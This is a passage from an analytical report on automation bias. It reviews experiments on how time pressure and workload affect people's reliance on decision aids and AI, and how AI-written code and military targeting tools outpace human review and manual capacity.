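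The calculation assumes her evidence is independent of the tool's. If both rely on the same faulty radar return, the head start counts the same evidence twice, and her accuracy falls below 90%. The calculation also assumes the tool is equally reliable on every track. If it is right 99% of the time about airliners and 60% of the time about unfamiliar aircraft, a head start of 0.87 is too small for the airliners and much too large for the unfamiliar aircraft.

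### What a check is worth

Checking means testing the tool's output against evidence that does not come from the tool. The operator might compare a recommendation with the IFF reply, call another unit that can see the aircraft, or read the reports behind a summary. All of these take time that she could spend on something else. A check pays when:

chance the tool is wrong × chance the check finds the error × loss avoided > minutes needed × value of a minute

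If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and a six-minute check finds 80% of its errors, each check has an 8% chance of catching an error (0.1 × 0.8). The check is worth doing if preventing the error is worth more than 75 minutes of the operator's time (6 / 0.08). Most people would spend six minutes to avoid an 8% chance of killing someone by mistake, but not to avoid an 8% chance of misfiling a routine report.

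Checking one report delays every report behind it in the queue, so a minute of checking causes about 19 times as much total delay when 19 reports are waiting as when one is. An operator may therefore be right to check on a quiet shift and to stop checking on a busy one, even if the tool and the stakes are exactly the same. When a decision is due in ten seconds, the operator has no such choice, because a six-minute check cannot finish in time.

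Errors get through quickly when the operator skips checks. Suppose she spends all her time checking, so she can complete ten checks an hour. Suppose also that recommendations arrive at even intervals and she picks which ones to check at random. In the last row of the table, her full check is replaced with a hypothetical one-minute check that finds 30% of errors.

| Recommendations per hour | Checks per hour | Errors by the tool | Errors she catches | Errors that pass | Share of all recommendations |
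|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 full checks | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 60 | 10 full checks | 6 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 8.7% |
| 60 | 60 quick checks | 6 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 7% |

When recommendations increase from ten to 60 an hour, uncaught errors increase 26-fold. The operator may not notice, because she works just as hard and still catches 0.8 errors an hour. Her experience of the tool is the same at both rates unless the missed errors have visible consequences and someone reports them to her.

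The quick check does better than the full one here because it finds more errors per minute, even though it finds fewer per check. Elimination by aspects similarly did better than the thorough rule in the simulation by Payne and colleagues. The quick check's advantage here depends on the assumed 30%, since a one-minute check that found fewer than about 13% of errors would find fewer in her hour than ten full checks. She could also do better than checking at random by using her full checks on the recommendations most likely to be wrong, if she could recognise them.

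She has to estimate the tool's error rate, largely from the errors she finds. If she believes the tool errs in 2% of cases when the true rate is 10%, a full check seems worthwhile only when the loss from an error exceeds 375 minutes of her time, five times the correct threshold. If she has stopped checking altogether, she finds no errors and has little reason to raise her estimate. A temporary backlog could therefore lead to a lasting habit of not checking, because her low estimate would remain after the queue had cleared.

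Whether the inequality holds can also depend on whose losses are counted. If the operator takes too long, her supervisor sees the queue grow and complains the same day, whereas the loss from a wrong recommendation she passes may fall on strangers, months later or without anyone tracing it to her. A six-minute check may then not be worthwhile for her, even though it would be if she counted everyone's losses.

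### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies of how people monitor automation and follow its advice. It focuses on attention, whereas the account so far has treated a skipped check as a choice, good or bad, about how to spend time. Complacency here means paying too little attention to an automated task because one assumes it is going well. The review found that this occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

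On the attentional account, an operator may look at the evidence and still fail to process it. For example, she may bring up the IFF reply, look at it, and confirm the engagement even though the reply came from a friendly aircraft. Drivers make a similar mistake when they look straight at an approaching motorcycle and pull out in front of it. The operator believes she has checked the recommendation, and a log of her screen would show that she opened the reply, but the check took time without helping her catch the error.

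Busy people would catch fewer errors under either account, so finding that they do cannot show which is right. Extra tasks make each minute more valuable, so checking becomes less worthwhile, but they also draw attention away from whatever the operator is looking at. A better test would record, each time an operator accepts a wrong recommendation, whether she looked at the contradicting evidence first and whether she can report what it was when asked immediately afterwards. The hidden boxes that Payne and colleagues used, or an eye-tracking camera, could record whether she looked.

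If she never looked at the IFF reply, she skipped the check, as the cost-benefit account predicts when time is short. If she looked but cannot say what the reply was, that favours the attentional account. If she looked, remembers the reply correctly and accepted the recommendation anyway, she noticed the conflict and gave the tool more weight than the reply, as the unhurried operator with a head start does in the drift-diffusion example. Whether or not that judgement was sound, it was not a failure of attention.

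The test has a weakness, because a brief glance may be a way of saving time. The students with 15 seconds spent about half a second on each box, and someone who reads that fast may knowingly accept that she will miss things. An experimenter would therefore need to repeat the test with plenty of time and a large reward for catching errors. Nearly all the errors should disappear if they came from trying to save time. If people still looked at the contradicting evidence for several seconds and could not report it, a wish to save time would be a poor explanation.

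How to improve checking depends on why it fails. If an operator skips checks because they take too much time or effort, she will probably resume them when she has fewer tracks to handle. If she looks at the information without taking it in, she may need a different display or task, because more time alone might not help.

### Why busy people may leave a tool unused

Time pressure can also keep people from using a tool that takes time to set up. In an experiment described in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kirlik, 1991), participants flew a simulated scout helicopter over partly forested country for 30 minutes at a time, looking for cargo and enemy craft. They also commanded four friendly helicopters by typing instructions into a text editor. The scout had an autopilot that could steer around trees to a chosen point, but it flew at no more than 75% of the maximum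 manual speed and used more fuel.

Five participants did the whole job alone. The experimenters expected them to switch on the autopilot whenever they had to type and fly by hand the rest of the time, but none did. Two used the autopilot almost all the time, one flew almost entirely by hand, and two switched between the modes regardless of whether they were typing.

Kirlik attributes this to the time it took to hand over control. Setting a destination and engaging the autopilot took five to ten seconds, and most typing sessions lasted five to 15 seconds, so a participant could spend as long setting up the autopilot as typing. Some messages were also urgent, and each second of delay in sending one raised the risk of losing a friendly helicopter.

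He then built a mathematical model to find the best policy under different conditions. In it, typing sessions last ten seconds on average and come 40 seconds apart, and the scout earns one point for each second it flies on autopilot. For a pilot who earns 1.4 points a second by hand and faces no penalty for delaying a message, the best policy depends on how long the autopilot takes to engage. If it takes one second, she does best to use it only while typing, which earns about 1.3 points a second overall. If it takes more than seven seconds, she does best to leave it off and let the scout drift to a halt while she types, which earns about 1.1 points a second because she flies for only 40 of every 50 seconds. When the penalty for delay is high, switching is worthwhile only if it takes a second or less.

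Based on these figures, participants who refused to switch may have been responding sensibly to a badly designed aid. The model doesn't show that they reasoned this way, and Kirlik doesn't claim that they did. With only five participants, personal habit could also explain much of the pattern.

In the model, slow switching favours using the autopilot either all the time or never. A pilot who flies worse than the autopilot does best to leave it on all the time, however long it takes to engage, but a better pilot facing slow controls and urgent messages should never turn it on. Someone who keeps a tool on permanently gets no practice at working without it, so a slow interface could contribute to dependence even though it discourages other people from using the tool at all.

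Many decision tools need no such preparation. In the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the recommendation appears on the screen whether or not the operator asks for it. She can accept it immediately, but she needs time to find grounds to refuse it. A deadline that would lead her to leave Kirlik's autopilot off would therefore make her more likely to accept the Patriot's recommendation.

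## What experiments show about reliance under time pressure and workload

Several experiments found that people followed a tool's recommendations more often when they were short of time. However, the largest experiment to measure this found no increase, and in some studies a deadline left people too little time to consult the tool at all.

### Finding targets, matching faces and screening luggage

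Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had participants look for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. The experimenters varied the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants under time pressure were more likely to follow the aid's recommendations than those who had longer to evaluate them. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable.

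Time pressure improved performance among people who would otherwise have relied on the aid too little. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) summarises related work by Rice and Keller, in which operators with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply with it and did as well as the aid or better. Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure might reduce under-reliance on good tools.

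The 2013 experiment also varied how hard the targets were to find, and time pressure helped less when they were easy to find. An operator who can spot a vehicle at a glance gains little from an aid, even when time is short.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that time pressure also makes people rely more on facial recognition software when they use it to help decide whether two images show the same person. It also reviews earlier research on matching without software, which shows that some time limits matter much more than others. In one experiment, people were about 60% accurate when they saw the faces for 0.2 seconds, but nearly 90% accurate whether they saw them for two seconds or for as long as they liked.

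In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave participants either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image of luggage. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid, and some had an unreliable one. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before participants inspected the image, and the shorter limit lowered performance with or without an aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection but before the final decision, and the shorter limit lowered performance only among participants without an aid.

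Time pressure did not improve performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. If the shorter time limit had made them follow the reliable aid much more often, their performance should have moved closer to the aid's. Any extra reliance therefore at most offset their poorer inspections.

Rosbach and colleagues cite Rieger and Manzey's work as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short, but the conclusions in its abstract concern performance. Performance can fall because people follow a good aid less often or because they inspect the image less well, so a fall in performance does not show that they relied on the aid less.

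### Planning missile strikes

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, studied a tool that ran only when people chose to use it. They analysed data from 16 participants, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who matched missiles on ships to planned missions. Each missile needed the right navigation equipment and warhead for its mission. Participants also tried to cover the most important missions, choose missiles likely to hit, and use ships due back in port soon. They could build the plan by hand or ask the software for one. The software's plan always met the strict requirements but was usually not the best possible.

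Each participant completed two scenarios. In the calm one, they had five minutes to produce a plan. The other began the same way, but after three and a half minutes new orders reversed the missions' priorities, and participants had to revise the plan in the remaining 90 seconds.

The researchers grouped participants by how often they called on the automation (never, once, or at least twice). Time pressure doubled the odds of being in a higher-use group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.16 to 3.42. It had no significant effect on overall performance or on the three action sequences that made up about 85% of what participants did on screen, such as browsing the missiles, selecting one and creating a match. The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate change in either.

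The extra calls may have resulted from the new orders rather than the deadline, because the orders gave participants a second planning problem. Participants might have pressed the button again even with an hour to spare. The number of calls did not differ significantly between the scenarios in the first three and a half minutes, so it is unlikely that one was simply harder from the start. But separating the effect of the deadline from that of the extra work would require a scenario with the same new orders and plenty of time.

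Interviews after the experiment suggest that pressure can also stop people from using a tool. Several participants said they realised afterwards that they should have used the automation when the orders changed, but were under too much pressure to think clearly. Others refused to use it at all because they didn't know the algorithm and believed they could do better by hand. The experimenters had the impression that the new orders disrupted these people most.

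The participant with the best result under pressure considered the algorithm good enough. After the new orders, he ran the automation and then changed the assignment of a pair of missiles by hand. He used the tool more, according to the data, but his high score came from combining its plan with his own correction.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues measured how far 28 pathology experts moved their estimates towards an AI's. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images without help, then did so again two weeks later with the AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

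Average reliance, measured by normalised weight of advice, rose from 0.48 without a countdown to 0.54 with one, a statistically significant difference. In a regression that predicted each final estimate from the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with the countdown, while the weight on the expert's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

Wrong advice overturned correct judgements equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 aided estimates (about 7%) in each condition. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold used for a type of DNA test.

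These results are compatible because a small change in an estimate rarely moves it across a threshold. Suppose an expert's first estimate is 40%, the AI's is 20%, and the truth is above 25%. If the expert gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.48, the final estimate is 30.4%. With a weight of 0.54 it is 29.2%, which is still on the correct side. The sample was also too small to detect a modest change. If overturned judgements had increased in proportion to average reliance, there would have been about 21 instead of 19.

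Some of the measured increase in reliance may come from how the experiment recorded each expert's own opinion. It used the expert's estimate from two weeks earlier, which was also hurried in the countdown condition. A hurried estimate reflects the expert's opinion less accurately, so it predicts the final answer less well. The regression can then attribute part of the expert's own influence to the AI, because their estimates tend to agree when both are close to the truth. The normalised measure has a related weakness, because it counts random changes between the two rounds as responses to advice.

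Rosbach and colleagues also suggest that time pressure made the overturned judgements worse. These judgements were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But each condition had only 19 cases, too few for the researchers to test the difference for significance. The cases also varied so widely that the standard error of the difference is about six points, even if each case is treated as independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

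The AI improved the experts' estimates overall:

| Average error, in percentage points | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Hurried experts with the AI had a lower average error than unhurried experts without it. The aided round always came second, so familiarity with the images may have helped a little despite the two-week gap. The AI's benefit looks larger under the countdown, but the difference was not statistically significant.

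### Reasoning problems with a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested people who could choose whether to consult a chatbot. They used seven Cognitive Reflection Test problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

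Study 1 had no time limit. It compared 121 people who worked alone with 238 who had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give the correct answer on some problems and the tempting wrong answer on others, with a short explanation each time.

Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People working alone answered 45.8% of the problems correctly, while those with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those with the chatbot were also more confident overall (77% compared with 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

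The 79.8% figure does not mean that the chatbot misled people in four cases out of five, because many would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. To estimate its effect, suppose that participants did as well as the unaided group whenever they left the chat closed, and that whenever they rejected wrong advice they found the right answer. They opened the chat on 52.8% of the problems for which it had a wrong answer, so their expected accuracy on those problems is:

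0.472 × 45.8% + 0.528 × 20.2% = 32.3%

This is close to the observed 31.5%. On these assumptions, opening the chat when it was wrong cut accuracy from about 46% to about 20%, turning roughly a quarter of the answers from right to wrong. That is still a serious effect, particularly since participants had no time limit.

Study 2 added a time limit for 228 of its 485 participants, who had 30 seconds for each problem. The other 257 had no limit. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one problem, which tested how well they did alone. Shaw and Nave expected the limit to make people rely more on the AI.

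| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed correct advice after opening it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice after opening it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy on the problem without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Accuracy of regular chat users when the AI was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy of regular chat users when the AI was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

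The results do not support a claim that the time limit made people defer much more to the AI. None of the three measures of reliance rose. The fall in accuracy when the AI was wrong, shown in the last row, is not evidence of greater deference. Greater deference should also have raised accuracy when the AI was right, but that fell by about the same amount.

Timeouts could still hide an increase in reliance. Shaw and Nave scored unanswered problems as wrong, so part of the lost accuracy may come from people who ran out of time. If unanswered problems also counted as failures to follow the advice, the table understates how often people followed it when they did answer.

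We can estimate how large this effect could be by assuming that timeouts caused the entire fall in following correct advice. In that case, about 16% of the problems on which people opened the chat timed out (1 − 67.4/80.3). If timeouts were equally common when the advice was wrong, people followed wrong advice in about 86% of the answers they submitted under the time limit, compared with 74.6% without one. The first assumption is extreme, because people in a hurry may also have rejected more correct advice.

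A correct chatbot softened the effect of the deadline. When the chatbot was correct, the time limit lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points among people who used the chat on two or more problems, and by more than 17 points among those who used it once or never. However, participants chose how much to use the chat, and regular users reported more trust in AI and less enjoyment of effortful thinking, so the groups differed in more than their use of the tool.

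### A chatbot at the start or end of a task

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 participants a longer problem. Each played a city council member deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water contamination it had caused, in return for the city dropping its lawsuits. They had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision.

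Some participants had no chatbot. The others could use one that had access to all the documents, for the first third of the time, the final third, or throughout. An essay earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for invented claims, repetition and writing errors.

| Chatbot available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
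|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

The effect of when participants got the chatbot clearly depended on how much time they had. Those who had it from the start did best with ten minutes and worst with 30. The evidence for individual comparisons is weaker. With ten minutes, participants who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it late, but not significantly better than those who never had it. With 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly in their essay scores.

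The memory results are clearer evidence that using a chatbot can be a disadvantage when time is ample. After 30 minutes, participants who had used the chatbot throughout recalled the main ideas of about two of the seven documents on average, compared with three for those who had worked without it, a significant difference. When participants had only ten minutes, both groups remembered about equally little.

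Early access to the chatbot also seems to have limited how many more arguments of their own people produced when they had extra time. Participants who worked without the chatbot, either throughout or at first, produced about two more in 30 minutes than in 10. For those who had the chatbot from the start, the increase was at most 0.3 arguments. Zhi and colleagues counted an argument as a participant's own if it did not appear in the chatbot's replies.

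The experiment measured essay quality, not reliance, but the researchers also looked for wording that the essays shared with the chatbot's replies. Among participants with early access, they found shared wording for 72% of those who had ten minutes and 94% of those who had 30. With continuous access, the figures were 64% and 85%. Shared wording is an imperfect sign of borrowing because everyone was writing about the same documents. Still, the figures give no indication that people with less time borrowed more.

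### Workload without a tighter deadline

Workload can be high without time pressure, so its effect has to be tested separately. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, ran two experiments with 40 people in total in a simple flight simulation. In the main one, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than people whose automation alternated between high and low reliability.

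When monitoring the automation was their only task, participants caught its failures efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether its reliability was constant. This suggests that an air-defence operator who could supervise the software well as her only task may supervise it badly while also handling radios and a log. The participants' mistakes were omission errors, so the result may not apply equally to a wrong recommendation that she has to confirm.

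Competing tasks are one cause of missed errors, but Rosbach and colleagues report in their literature review that other researchers have found automation bias even when people do only one task. They also mention the suggestion that a tool's output may be hard to verify.

High workload may also lead people to use tools they distrust. Daly's US Air Force thesis, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (2002), reports an experiment that varied participants' workload and their trust in the automation during a simulated command-and-control task. Participants who trusted the automation used it more, but a high workload weakened that relationship. Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004) also describe the experiment in *The Influence of Task Load and Automation Trust on Deception Detection*.

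A busy operator who doubts a tool may use it because she cannot cope without it, which would weaken the link between trust and use. The link could also weaken if busy operators who trusted the tool used it less, for instance because they had no time to operate it. Researchers cannot tell from the weaker link alone which of these happened.

In a prescribing experiment, however, medical students who made omission errors when software advice was wrong or missing had a lower mental load than those who avoided them. For *The Effect of Cognitive Load and Task Complexity on Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2018) gave 120 students correct advice, incorrect advice or no advice as they prescribed medicines for simulated patients. More complex cases increased the students' mental load, as the researchers expected.

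A likely reason is that checking takes effort. A student who compares a prescription with the patient's allergies and other medicines will report more effort than one who accepts what the screen shows. Measured workload therefore depends partly on how carefully someone checks, and a study that only compares workload with errors could make high workload seem to prevent errors. To find out whether being busy causes errors, experimenters have to assign the extra tasks themselves, as Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh did.

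### Why the results differ

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect reliance:

| Study | Task and participants | Pressure | Tool | Result under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | Finding targets from a drone | Less time | High or low reliability | Followed the aid more |
| Boussemart and colleagues | Planning missile strikes, 16 people | 90 seconds to replan after new orders | Valid plans, usually not the best | Called the tool more, with no significant change in strategy |
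| Rieger and Manzey | Screening luggage | 4.5 or 9 seconds | High or low reliability | No improvement in performance |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Estimating tumour cells, 28 experts | 10 seconds or no limit | Highly accurate on about half of images | Moved further towards advice, with no more correct judgements overturned |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 2 | Reasoning problems, 485 people | 30 seconds or no limit | Right or wrong at random | No measured increase in consulting or following the AI |
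| Zhi and colleagues | Writing a reasoned decision, 393 people | 10 or 30 minutes | General chatbot with access to the documents | Early access gave better essays than late access |
| Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh | Flight simulation, 40 people | One task or several | Constant or alternating reliability | Missed more of the automation's failures when busy |
| Biros, Daly and Gunsch | Simulated command and control | Low or high task load | High or low trust | Weaker link between trust and use |
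| Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera | Prescribing, 120 medical students | Simple or complex cases | Correct, incorrect or no advice | Omission errors went with lower mental load |

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Calling a tool, following its advice and moving an estimate towards it are different actions, and one can change without the others. The pathologists moved their estimates further towards the AI's but did not reverse correct judgements more often. A participant in the missile experiment could call the automation twice and discard both plans. Luggage screening and essay scores measure how well a person and a tool perform together, which can stay the same if extra reliance on the tool makes up for the person's weaker judgement.

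The tool's accuracy determines whether extra reliance helps. For a choice between two answers, the change in accuracy is:

tool's accuracy × rise in following right advice − tool's error rate × rise in following wrong advice

Suppose that an air-defence operator follows 95% of correct recommendations and 50% of wrong ones when unhurried, and that a deadline raises these figures to 98% and 80%. The deadline then increases her accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points if the tool is right 95% of the time (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 30), but reduces it by 3.6 points if the tool is right 80% of the time. Her accuracy stays the same if the tool is right about 91% of the time.

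That threshold is high because she already followed nearly all of the correct advice. An operator who had been ignoring much of it, like the unhurried ones in Rice and Keller's work, has more to gain. If a deadline makes such an operator follow correct advice 95% of the time instead of 75%, and wrong advice 60% of the time instead of 40%, she benefits whenever the tool is right more than half the time. A deadline can therefore improve a sceptical operator's decisions and worsen those of a trusting operator who uses the same tool.

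Experience may matter more than a moderate deadline. Rosbach and colleagues grouped their experts into four bands by experience, from less than five years to more than 15, and reliance fell by about 0.06 with each higher band, as much as it rose under the countdown. However, only two experts were in the lowest band, and people who stay in pathology for 15 years may differ in other ways from those who have just begun. Experience with a tool can have the opposite effect. One participant in the missile study, a US Air Force officer who had long used computers to design flight plans, said his training had taught him to trust the automation, and he accepted its solution as good enough.

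The timing of advice could also explain some of the differences. In the luggage experiments, both aids protected performance from the shorter time limit only when the advice came after people had inspected the image themselves. People who have already inspected the image can compare the advice with what they saw. If the advice comes first, they may inspect less thoroughly or spend part of their 4.5 seconds considering it. The two orders were tested in separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments could have contributed. In the essay task, late access was the worst arrangement under time pressure, so delaying a tool helps only if people still have time to use it.

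Kirlik attributed people's reluctance to switch to an autopilot to the time needed to use it. The time needed to use a tool may also explain the sharpest contrast here, between the pathologists and the people solving reasoning problems. The AI's estimate was on the pathologists' screen from the start, so using it took almost no time. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chat, type a question and read the reply within 30 seconds, then enter their answer. In the essay task, 38% of participants who had ten minutes and got access to the chatbot late said they could not use it effectively.

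The air-defence operator is closer to the pathologists because she does not have to ask for recommendations. The drone study is also closer to her situation than the chatbot studies are, and it too found more reliance under time pressure. But none of these experiments tested a trained crew using a tool that is nearly always right in a setting where their mistakes could kill people.

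## How using the tools creates more data, more speed and less ability to work without them

An organisation can become dependent on a tool through a series of reasonable choices. The tool produces more output than people can review, managers raise targets to match that output and plan staffing around it, and people get less practice working by hand. Any of these changes can happen without the others.

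### Output that someone has to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by counting merged pull requests, which are code changes added to the shared version, normally after a colleague has reviewed them. Its AI tools write code instead of recommending decisions, but a reviewer is in much the same position as an operator, because she has to accept or refuse the software's output.

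The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI use probably explains only part of this increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase.

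The company also had more active developers by then, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, leaving each with about twice as many to review. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 pull requests' worth of work:

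| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. Approvals without comment nearly tripled, though some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the number of pull requests understates how much there was to read.

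The company filled most of the gap with more software. AI reviewers examined about 19% of pull requests at the start and 84% at the end. Review bots also gave people more to read, writing about half of all comments on pull requests.

Research suggests that AI reviewers notice different things in scientific papers than human reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a panel of three AI reviewers picked out 83.0% of the parts of papers that a human panel criticised, but made only 46.3% of the human panel's specific criticisms. The AI reviewers also repeated one another far more than the humans did, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would. But 81.8% of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct, which makes AI reviewers useful alongside people.

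The organisers of AAAI-26, an AI conference, tried AI reviews of the submitted papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a survey in which 53.9% of respondents found the reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the reviews had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Reviewing a paper differs from reviewing code, but if AI code reviewers have similar gaps, the 99 pull requests in the table's last column probably contain errors a person would have noticed.

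### What happened to quality

The company's own figures show no sudden drop in quality. Developers merged 91% of pull requests at the start and 85% at the end, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. After allowing for size, pull requests the company labelled as AI-authored were as likely to be merged as others by the same developer in the same month. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-authored changes was merged.

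Reviewers also checked AI-authored code rather than simply approving it. After the target was announced, AI-authored pull requests received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

These results are evidence against the idea that faster output leads directly to worse work, but they are weaker evidence about slow damage. A stable merge rate means little if reviewers have become more lenient. Reversals reflect only the mistakes that somebody notices, and neither measure captures outages or code that becomes hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI mainly for safer changes.

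### Saved time becomes a higher target

Suppose an intelligence analyst can assess 10 reports an hour by hand and 20 with a tool. She could use the tool to assess 10 in half an hour and spend the other half hour checking them. If her manager raises the target to 20, she has no time left for checking. She also becomes dependent on the tool, because without it she would meet only half her target, even though she is as skilled as before.

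At the software company, the higher target came before most of the gains. Developers worked more with the faster tools. Their active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The target counted merged pull requests, so it rewarded the extra output regardless of how much review each one received. He and colleagues recommend also setting targets for the coverage and depth of review.

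However, output barely changed when the target was announced. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use. The study also has no similar company without a target for comparison, so it cannot show whether review would have declined anyway once the developers had the tools.

Employers can also require people to use the tools. He and colleagues mention that Shopify made effective AI use a basic expectation of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Such rules make it harder to go back to working by hand, even on tasks where the tool helps little.

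Military planners have proposed much steeper increases. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that US Army leaders hoped software would let firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people had to make all of these decisions, with one person handling each, they would have 72 seconds per decision. A cell of 2,000 would have two hours. The Army's hope was not tied to a particular cell size, but with a small staff, such a high rate of decisions can quickly use up the time a tool saves.

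Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these tools increase the pace and scale of military decisions while making recommendations that are hard to verify independently. An article in War Room (2026), published by the US Army War College, predicts that people will relieve the resulting bottlenecks by bundling decisions. In air defence, that might mean confirming ten recommendations at once. Both are arguments about what is likely to happen, not measurements. They fit the earlier calculation of the value of a check, in which each minute of checking delays more decisions when the queue is longer.

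Faster work at one stage can create a need for tools at the next. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, warn that artillery units with faster targeting software will soon run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. They propose another AI tool to plan the resupply. If the Army adopts it, losing either tool would slow the artillery.

### Staffing to fit the tool

Probasco is also the source of a widely repeated claim that 20 people with AI can do targeting work that once took 2,000. The 20 belonged to the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites and other sensors, highlights possible targets for analysts to review, and passes strike requests up the chain of command. The study reports that the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

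The comparison is between exercises and a war. The corps developed its methods in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one exercise in June 2023. The team doesn't say whether "performance" means the number of targets, the time taken for each or the accuracy of the results. It also doesn't separate the software's contribution from nearly 20 years of other improvements, such as better sensors.

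Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco later made a stronger claim, that the work had "required" 2,000 people in 2003. But a wartime cell can have 2,000 people without needing them all. The figures also describe two different cells, not one that the Army cut from 2,000 people to 20.

Even so, a comparison like this can shape future staffing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that equally large improvements are possible elsewhere, including in planning air missions, which now takes 72 hours. They expect these tools to reduce the number of people needed while preserving quality and human judgement.

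Taken at face value, the ratio implies that 20 people working by hand could do about 1% of the work. An army that used this ratio to staff its cells could not fall back on manual work if the software failed. Calling in more people might not be enough, because the Maven system gives fire-support staff access to satellite data that they can't easily get without it.

An organisation can become dependent on automated tools without cutting staff. The software company had more reviewers in 2026 than in early 2025, but they could not have given every pull request as much attention as before. At the same number of reviews per person, the company would have needed about 30% more reviewers than it had for humans to review 89% of the new volume.

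### How unaided skill fades

An organisation can lose the ability to work without a tool even if none of its staff forget how. Suppose a fifth of a unit's staff leave each year and their replacements train only with the tool. After three years, about half of the staff have worked without it (0.8³ = 51%), and after five years only about a third have. The unit can then do less manual work, even if the remaining experienced staff are as good at it as ever.

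At the software company, He and colleagues found the largest gain among managers, whose output of pull requests rose by about 86% when they started using AI. The researchers think that AI let managers who had written little code contribute more. This is a benefit, but some of the new capacity would probably disappear if the managers lost the tool.

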